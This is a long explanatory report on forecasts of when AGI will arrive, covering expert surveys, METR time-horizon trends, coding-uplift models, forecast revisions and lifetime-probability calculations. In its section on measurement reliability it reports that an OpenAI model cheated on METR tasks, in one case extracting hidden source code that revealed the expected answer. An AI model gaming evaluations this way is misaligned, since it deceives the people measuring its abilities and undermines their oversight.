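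Each researcher supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and merge the curves into one, and that both steps require judgement. A date as distant as 2116 depends heavily on the shape of curve the analyst chose.

How forecasts are combined can matter just as much. Suppose five forecasters give AGI a 10%, 10%, 15%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040. Their median is 15% and their average is 41%. Someone who reads only the median won't learn that two of the five consider AGI by 2040 very likely.

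Even careful institutions make mistakes at this stage. In an early wave, LEAP's panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The institute first presented those percentages as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous critic titotal objected that a forecaster who was certain 2030 would be a mixed picture, with a quarter of the panel calling it rapid, could answer 25% while giving almost no chance to a world that most experts would call rapid. The institute corrected its wording in *Introducing LEAP*. A commenter on titotal's post added that the baseline scenario was already faster than several outside forecasts, and perhaps faster than anything the panelists would have proposed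 unprompted.

With those cautions, the main dates compare as follows.

| Who answered | When | What has to arrive | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | AI better than top-tenth professionals at non-physical work, as most of the panel sees it | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 |
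| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and the early predictions have a poor reputation. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions. Most commonly, the predicted date was about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the year of the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to those of amateurs. Every prediction whose date has passed was too early, but this was inevitable because human-level AI hasn't arrived. Any predictions that are too late can't be identified until it does.

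Alexander describes a related suspicion called Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. The suspicion is that forecasters favor a date near enough to interest people but distant enough that they will probably have retired by then. If the law held strictly, the expected date would move back by a year every year. A survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 produced a median of 2040 to 2050, and LEAP's experts in 2026 said 2050, which suggests that the expected date has stayed roughly the same as it has drawn closer. But the LEAP experts' overall figure of about 2057 is still 31 years away, which fits Platt's observation. The respondents and definitions differ too much for the comparison to show whether the law holds.

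Milestones that can now be checked are a fairer test of the forecasts. In 2023, Alexander checked the 32 that 352 researchers had dated in the 2016 survey. Their median date had been too early for six and too late for six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been very confident that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. They correctly expected AI to write a passable high-school history essay in 2023.

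The researchers' score has since got worse. The check couldn't count long-range forecasts that weren't yet due, including a median forecast of 2066 for AI proving theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, which makes that median about forty years late.

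The 2022 survey's forecasts soon proved inaccurate. Nine milestones came sooner than respondents expected, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none came later. ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had predicted waits of four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would reach championship level at poker in 2027, which it had already done in 2019. Alexander found that the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had kept predicting the same wait. He suspects that many respondents pick whatever number of years sounds suitable for a hard problem, an approach that happened to give roughly accurate forecasts in 2016.

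Specialists in forecasting have done no better on AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and AI experts gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It won one in July 2025. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions in which Metaculus forecasters beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI.

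LEAP has been running for little more than a year, and its panel has mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd reports that AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. In the spring of 2026 the panel predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and before some members had replied, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to what the panel expected by the end of the year.

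The largest forecasting error has been in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026.

Todd scored how well superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and he himself had predicted AI progress over the past 18 months, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd has some stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he found that his own forecasts were also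 too slow, and most of the targets are public test scores that readers can check.

These misses probably justify moving the AGI dates somewhat earlier, but by less than they suggest, because they mostly concern mathematics, programming and company revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and the 2016 researchers were too optimistic about how soon AI would fold laundry. LEAP's definition requires AI to excel in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation where AI improves most slowly, and early successes in mathematics have limited bearing on that.

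We also can't tell whose long-range date to trust from how well people make short-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected AI at the level of the every-task question by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect test scores to rise rapidly and still expect a long wait, if she thinks the tests measure little of what a job requires. The disagreement may not be settled until AGI arrives or the predicted dates pass without it.

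LEAP's members have slightly raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated it on a ten-point scale of technologies, where 8 is electricity and 10 is the rise of humans. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most individuals barely changed their ratings. A panel that has underestimated progress and is slowly correcting itself may well bring its AGI date forward again.

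### Reading a new survey

1. Find out who received the questions, how many replied, and whether holding a particular view would have led someone into the group in the first place.
2. Read the full definition of what has to arrive. Check whether it includes robots, a maximum price, public release or actual use by firms, since any of these can add years.
3. Look for the dates on which people answered. A report from 2026 may rest on answers from 2023.
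4. See whether the median year assumes that AGI arrives at all. If it does, multiply.
5. Ask for the quartiles. If only a median is available, treat it as one point on a spread at least as wide as LEAP's.
6. Check whether the same people predicted anything that has since come due, and in which direction they missed.
7. If the same people answered a differently worded version of the question, compare the two results before using either.

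## What trends and models say about when

Researchers can also estimate a date by measuring how fast AI is improving and extending the trend until it reaches a level that seems to matter. Most of these dates are earlier than the expert panel's 2050, and some are earlier than the Metaculus forecasters' 2033. Each date depends on a guess that the trend will continue and a guess about which level would amount to AGI.

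### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

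chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon, which METR calculates from the same curve, is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The even odds of success at that length are an average, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

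The measurement has become less reliable as AI has improved. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The margin of error on the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

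### Extending the line

For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that steady doubling described the growth in horizons much better than a straight line. The doubling time depends on the start date used. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 3.6 months (about 110 days) that Faisal reported for recent models falls between the last two.

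Extending the trend means dividing the target length by the present one, counting the doublings in that ratio and multiplying by the doubling time. If the horizon in November 2026 was a working week of 40 hours, a target of a working year of 2,000 hours would be 50 times as long, or about 5.6 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | When the horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
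| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | Spring 2028 |
| 3.6 months | Faisal's figure for recent models | Summer 2028 |
| 130.8 days | METR's trend since 2023 | Late 2028 |
| 196.5 days | METR's trend since 2019 | Late 2029 |

An error in the starting point has little effect on the projected dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A plausible systematic error made the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the 3.6-month rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test might matter more: if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks are longer than estimated, and the true trend is different.

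Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the years when AI was moving through the easier range may make progress look faster than it was. But horizons have kept growing quickly well beyond 30 minutes, so this can't explain the whole trend.

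The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam found that test-based estimates were 33 times the task lengths AI manages inside OpenAI, and that the gap was widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend. If the gap stayed at 33 times, each date in the table would come five doublings later, or about 15 months at the fastest rate and 32 months at the slowest. If it keeps widening, the delay could be far longer.

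Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a smaller gap. It estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that the gap isn't growing rapidly. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. Because horizons vary this much within software alone, a single number is unlikely to describe AI's abilities.

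### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids some of these problems by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on about 21%.

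A success rate can't keep doubling, so extending this trend requires a different curve. One option is to extend the odds of success, which rose about 27-fold in 13 months. Another 27-fold rise would bring the success rate to about 95% in December 2027. Two data points are too few to test whether that curve is right, and the last few projects may be much harder than the rest.

The index is still some of the best evidence that the gains extend beyond tasks a computer can grade. Its main limitation is that freelance projects start with a brief and end with a finished product. Much of an office job is working out what needs doing, remembering what happened last year and dealing with colleagues, so an agent could complete every project in the index and still be a poor replacement for an employee.

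### A simple model of coding uplift

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group used to base its forecasts on time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers. In August 2026 it began giving more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

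An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus one, which is the extra speed that AI provides. It assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant rate. The wait is then:

wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table repeats the calculation with other inputs.

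| Present uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait from August 2026 | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 10 months | 4.25 | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.04x | 10 months | 8.9 | 89 months | Early 2034 |

If the doubling time is twice as long, so is the wait. Cutting the present uplift from 2x to 1.04x also about doubles the wait, because the extra speed falls from 100% to 4% and it takes more than four further doublings to make up the difference. The target matters much less, since raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

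The two inputs that matter most are also hard to measure. The 1.04x figure is the low end of the 1.04x to 1.2x uplift found in a METR study. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, so Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The 4x figure comes from an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup. People are bad at estimating this, and employees of an AI company may be inclined to overstate how much its product helps.

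The doubling time has a weaker basis. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and at 4x seven months later, which implies a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened that to about 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually good for its date, and then to 5 months, partly in deference to two researchers who thought growth was slower. Part of the increase may come from comparing unlike groups, because the earlier figure is the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. A constant bias in the employees' answers might not affect the rate much.

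Experiments could eventually replace the surveys. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This is good evidence of a large improvement between the two models, but it comes from a single task. Because every participant used AI, the pilot also can't measure the total uplift, which the forecasting model takes as an input.

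The group got similar dates from revenue and time horizons as from coding uplift, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods. They concede that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

### What automated coding leaves out

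This model's target is not AGI but an "Automated Coder", which exists once the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI might still be bad at judging which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste, and unable to do the work of a lawyer or a hospital manager.

The group's later milestones require more than coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. The group expects these milestones to follow quickly because automated coders would speed up the research needed to reach them. If coding is not the bottleneck in that research, they could take a long time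 to arrive.

The dates also assume that companies and governments let AI develop as fast as is technically feasible. Again, a median doesn't show how widely the possible dates are spread. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the full model. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which leaves a 1 in 5 chance that even coding takes more than eight years to automate.

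### How the group's forecasts have moved

The group first moved its forecasts to later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group already expected later dates than 2027 when it published *AI 2027*.

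Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that time horizons had kept growing at the faster rate with new models. Another was that Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The August update made only small changes.

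Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience that spring. In January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and by early March her forecast already looked much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The group also compares events with *AI 2027*. A pace of 100% would mean that AI was advancing as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the pace at about 65% in February and revised it to about 75% in July. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures the group chose and how it combined them. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

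That average includes some large misses. A critic writing for Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected test scores and data-centre construction, while the group's own estimate put coding uplift at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue suggests that AI is good at more than tests, since customers are paying for something, but it doesn't measure uplift. The scenario did worse on politics, predicting that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, which the group says doesn't seem to have happened.

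The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

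They changed their minds mainly because of METR's October assessment of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's combined score on a range of tests had been rising by about 15 points a year and was now rising by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the roughly 1.7x acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs.

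An acceleration of 1.7x in overall progress means AI must have made researchers considerably more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

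There are good reasons not to accept that conclusion yet. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and 1.1 would barely be an acceleration. The 80% figure is explicitly a guess. METR concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that. The assessment also covers only one company for one year. Lifland and colleagues published within five days and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

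The revisions are a reason to treat these forecasts with caution. In January this group expected automated coding in the early 2030s, and by November it expected the harder milestone in 2027. The group was right to respond to new evidence, but forecasts that move by several years within ten months could easily move again, in either direction.

### Slow adoption, and limits on data, power and chips

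Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slower future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change much more slowly than technology. Factory owners got little benefit from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around it. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption.

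AI may spread faster than earlier technologies. People can use new software the day it comes out, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption. But hospitals and courts can't change their procedures in two months, and many have good reasons not to move that quickly.

Slow adoption affects some predictions much more than others. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Under this report's definition, AGI can arrive before it is put to work. Slow adoption doesn't necessarily postpone the danger either, since a company could have a dangerous system in its own data centre long before most firms were using one.

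The argument bears on the date of AGI if AI has to learn some jobs by doing them. Developers can train AI on mathematics and code by letting it make millions of attempts and checking the results automatically. They can't do that with decisions whose results take years to appear, such as which line of research to pursue. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America, that he wasn't surprised that AI fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update. If judgement improves only through slow experience of real work, AI could automate coding years before it reaches AGI.

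A limited supply of computing power could also slow AI progress. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by at least a thousand. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and even the richest companies can't increase their spending a thousandfold, so this growth will probably slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to slow, along with growth in the number of human researchers. More efficient methods could make up for some of the slowdown, particularly if AI is now helping to find them.

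Data is harder to assess. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that the supply of useful training data improves in step with AI methods. Lifland suspects that modelling data separately would make his dates somewhat later, at least if AI-generated training data can't fully replace human-generated data.

The limits haven't visibly slowed progress so far. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But a shortage might come with little warning, and investors could lose confidence and stop funding new data centres even if the technology kept improving.

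### Which signals to trust

Sarma and colleagues trust trends in AI development much more than specific dates, because rewording a survey question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They consider trends in computing power informative because they follow from the economics of hardware, and investment informative because investors are risking their own money. They also see value in scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computing power used in training and the resulting model's performance. Finally, they trust the direction in which forecasts have moved, since surveys, prediction markets and models have all shifted toward earlier dates.

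That ranking seems right, with some reservations about investment. Investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s and on fibre-optic cable around 2000, although both technologies proved very useful. Heavy spending makes it very likely that AI companies will have much more computing power in 2028 than now, but it is weaker evidence that this will be enough for AGI.

Models based on computing power also have a mixed record. In 2020 Cotra published an influential model that used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to judge how much AI would need. Its median date was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that such models give about 2030 with more recent data.

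Independent checks on these forecasts are scarce. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test the influential models as rigorously as they test climate models, and want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose future they predict. A small circle of people produces many of the best-known forecasts. The AI Futures Project takes its time horizons from METR, and its November revision rests largely on one METR assessment. Kokotajlo chose his 5-month doubling time partly because he respects the opinion of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Cotra, who works at METR, thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her November essay. Specialists in a small field naturally talk to each other, but when several of them announce earlier dates in the same week, their announcements are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

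Forecasts can also change what they predict, which Sarma and colleagues list as a limitation of current methods. An investor who reads that AGI is two years away may fund a data centre that brings it closer. Companies' plans and outsiders' forecasts can reinforce each other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project counts the confidence of some company researchers as modest evidence that automated research is coming soon.

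A forecast can also help prevent what it describes. When Lifland and colleagues published their November dates, they also called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If companies and governments took that advice, AGI would probably arrive later than 2027, and it would be hard to tell whether the forecast had been wrong.

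## Turning a forecast into a chance within one's own lifetime

A forecast for AGI is the same for everyone, but a person's chance of living to see it depends on her age. To find that chance, take each future year, multiply the probability that AGI arrives in it by the person's probability of still being alive, and add the products:

lifetime chance = p(2027) × s(2027) + p(2028) × s(2028) + …

Here p is the probability that AGI first arrives in a given year, s is the probability that the person is alive then, and the sum continues until s is practically zero. In the calculation below, AGI has a 1.8% chance of arriving in 2050 and the 40-year-old has an 89% chance of being alive, so that year adds 1.6 percentage points to her total.

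The formula treats her death and the arrival of AGI as unrelated, which may not be quite right. For example, fast progress in AI might bring better medicine before it brings AGI, and then she would be more likely to be alive for an arrival in the 2060s than the formula implies.

### The panel's forecast, year by year

The overall chances worked out earlier for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel are about 20% by the end of 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2099. The other 20% covers arrival after 2099 and no arrival at all. The panel gave no figures for the years in between, so the simplest assumption is that arrival is equally likely in every year within a period. That makes the yearly chance about 1.5% until 2039, 1.8% until 2050, 1.3% until 2065 and 0.6% for the rest of the century. Adding up the yearly chances to the end of 2056 gives roughly 48% within thirty years.

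These figures combine two medians, one for whether AGI arrives this century and one for when, so the result may not match any actual expert's view. Suppose three experts give AGI a 99%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving this century. If it does arrive, they give it, in the same order, a 90%, 30% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances by 2050 are 89%, 24% and 10%. Their median is 24%, and none is close to 40%. Fitting a curve to each person's answers before combining them, as Adamczewski describes for the surveys of AI researchers, would avoid the problem, but it requires the individual answers. The 48% could easily be wrong by several points for this reason alone.

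### The 40-year-old's chance

The survival figures come from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), which applies the death rates of 2024 to 100,000 imaginary newborns throughout their lives. Of these, 96,428 reach 40 and 78,082 reach 70. Dividing the second number by the first gives a 40-year-old an 81% chance of reaching 70.

The yearly chance of AGI is constant within each period, so her average chance of being alive during the period can replace her separate chances for each year.

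| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Her age | Average chance that she is alive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 20% | 40 to 53 | 98.3% | 19.7% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 53 to 64 | 92.7% | 18.5% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 64 to 79 | 77.9% | 15.6% |
| 2066–2099 | 20% | 79 to 113 | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| Total | 80% | | | 57.5% |

Her lifetime chance is just over 57%. It is higher than the thirty-year figure of 48% because she will probably live for more than thirty years. The thirty-year figure falls to 45% after accounting for the chance that she dies first.

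The life table adds little uncertainty. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, gives about 59% for a woman of 40 and 55% for a man. Both tables are period tables, which hold death rates at one year's level. The agency's *2024 OASDI Trustees Report* assumes instead that death rates will keep falling, so the true figures are probably slightly higher. They can't be much higher, since even someone certain to live to 2100 would have only the panel's 80%. The figures would be lower in a country where people live shorter lives.

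This is her chance of living to see AGI. Whether AGI would do her any harm is a separate matter.

### Earlier and later forecasts

Other groups' forecasts differ from the panel's by decades. For a short-timeline forecast, this calculation uses the Metaculus figures that 80,000 Hours reported for February 2026, which were 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In October 2025, the page for the same question, which Anthony (2020) posted, gave a 75% chance by June 2045. For the remaining 25%, the calculation assumes that 20 points are spread evenly over the rest of the century and 5 are left for later or never. That 5% is more than the 1.7% that Metaculus forecasters put on dates after 2199 in February 2025.

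One long forecast comes from 2023, when AI researchers gave a 10% chance of automating every occupation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and 80,000 Hours adds an intermediate figure of 20% by 2079. The calculation excludes anything after 2116. Neither this forecast nor the Metaculus one exactly matches the definition of AGI used here, because the Metaculus question requires robotics and the researchers' question includes physical jobs.

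Someone who doesn't know which group to believe can mix the forecasts, weighting each by how much she trusts it. The AI Futures Project combines its three forecasting methods this way in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The mixture below gives half the weight to the panel and a quarter to each of the others. Because the formula only multiplies and adds, she can average the lifetime chances with the same weights.

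| Age in December 2026 | Panel | Short forecast | Long forecast | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 77% | 93% | 41% | 72% |
| 20 | 71% | 89% | 27% | 65% |
| 40 | 57% | 82% | 17% | 54% |
| 70 | 26% | 63% | 10% | 31% |

The weights are a judgement, and other people would choose differently. There is a good case for giving the short forecast more weight, because Todd found that recent forecasts had nearly all been too slow. The panel's median expert did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until 2030, while Todd's own forecast of about six hours by the end of 2026 seemed to be on track in October. The long forecast deserves some weight in case there is an obstacle that nobody has noticed, although the researchers who produced it gave much earlier dates when asked about tasks. For the 40-year-old, moving ten percentage points of weight from the long forecast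 to the short one raises the combined chance by about six and a half points.

Age matters most when AGI is far off. A 70-year-old's chance of living to see AGI is about two-thirds of a newborn's on the short forecast, but a quarter on the long one.

### Whether the disagreement shrinks over thirty years

People sometimes suggest that disagreements about timelines matter less over a lifetime, because forecasters who disagree about the next five years will agree about the next thirty. We can test this claim with the same forecasts.

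| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2031 | Chance by the end of 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 38% | 79% |
| Panel | 8% | 48% |
| Long | 5% | 15% |
| Mixture | 14% | 47% |

The suggestion is about half right. The short forecast is nearly five times as high as the panel's over five years, but only 1.6 times as high over thirty. Over the same change in horizon, however, the ratio of the panel's forecast to the long one rises from 1.7 to 3.3, and the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts almost doubles, from 33 to 65 percentage points. This is because most of the short forecast's probability falls within thirty years, along with some of the panel's, but very little of the long one's.

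A person can dismiss fewer of these forecasts over a longer period. Someone who ignores any risk below 10% could ignore AGI over the next five years under either the panel's forecast or the long one, but over thirty years she couldn't ignore it under any of the three. So people who expect AGI in 2033 and people who expect it in 2057 have little reason to argue about whether it concerns a 40-year-old, though they still have plenty to argue about when deciding what to do next year.

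### What a sceptic has to believe

The calculation also works backwards. Suppose someone thinks there is less than a 5% chance of AGI in the next thirty years. If q is the chance that it arrives in any one year, given that it hasn't arrived already, then the chance of getting through thirty years without it is (1 − q)^30. That chance is above 95% only if q is below about 0.17%, or 1 in 585. At that rate, the median date for AGI would be around 2430.

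According to Arias and colleagues, a 40-year-old has 41 years left on average, so the yearly chance would have to be below about 0.125%, or 1 in 800, to keep the lifetime chance below 5%.

The yearly chance need not be constant. A sceptic might think that today's methods will never lead to AGI and that replacing them will take at least twenty years. She could then allow a yearly chance of about 0.5% in the final decade and still keep the total under 5%. This position is coherent, but she has to be very sure about those twenty years. If she thinks there is even a 10% chance that she is wrong about today's methods, and that AGI would probably arrive by 2056 in that case, her total is over 5%.

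Even the long forecast gives 15% by 2056, three times the sceptic's limit. That doesn't prove her wrong, since a group of researchers can be wrong. But low probabilities in this field have a poor record. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027, and it did so more than a year before the deadline. Things with a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen, so this case shows little by itself, but forecasters have made many errors in the same direction.

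### Common errors

Treating the median forecast as a fixed date gives the wrong chance of living to see AGI. If AGI were certain to arrive at the end of 2050, the 40-year-old would have an 88% chance of seeing it, which is her chance of surviving to 64. On the panel's forecast, her chance is 57%, because AGI may come much later or never. For a 70-year-old, using the fixed date makes the chance too low. She has a 16% chance of reaching 94 but a 26% chance of seeing AGI, because it may come well before 2050. Old people who hear a median date beyond their life expectancy may wrongly conclude that the subject is irrelevant to them.

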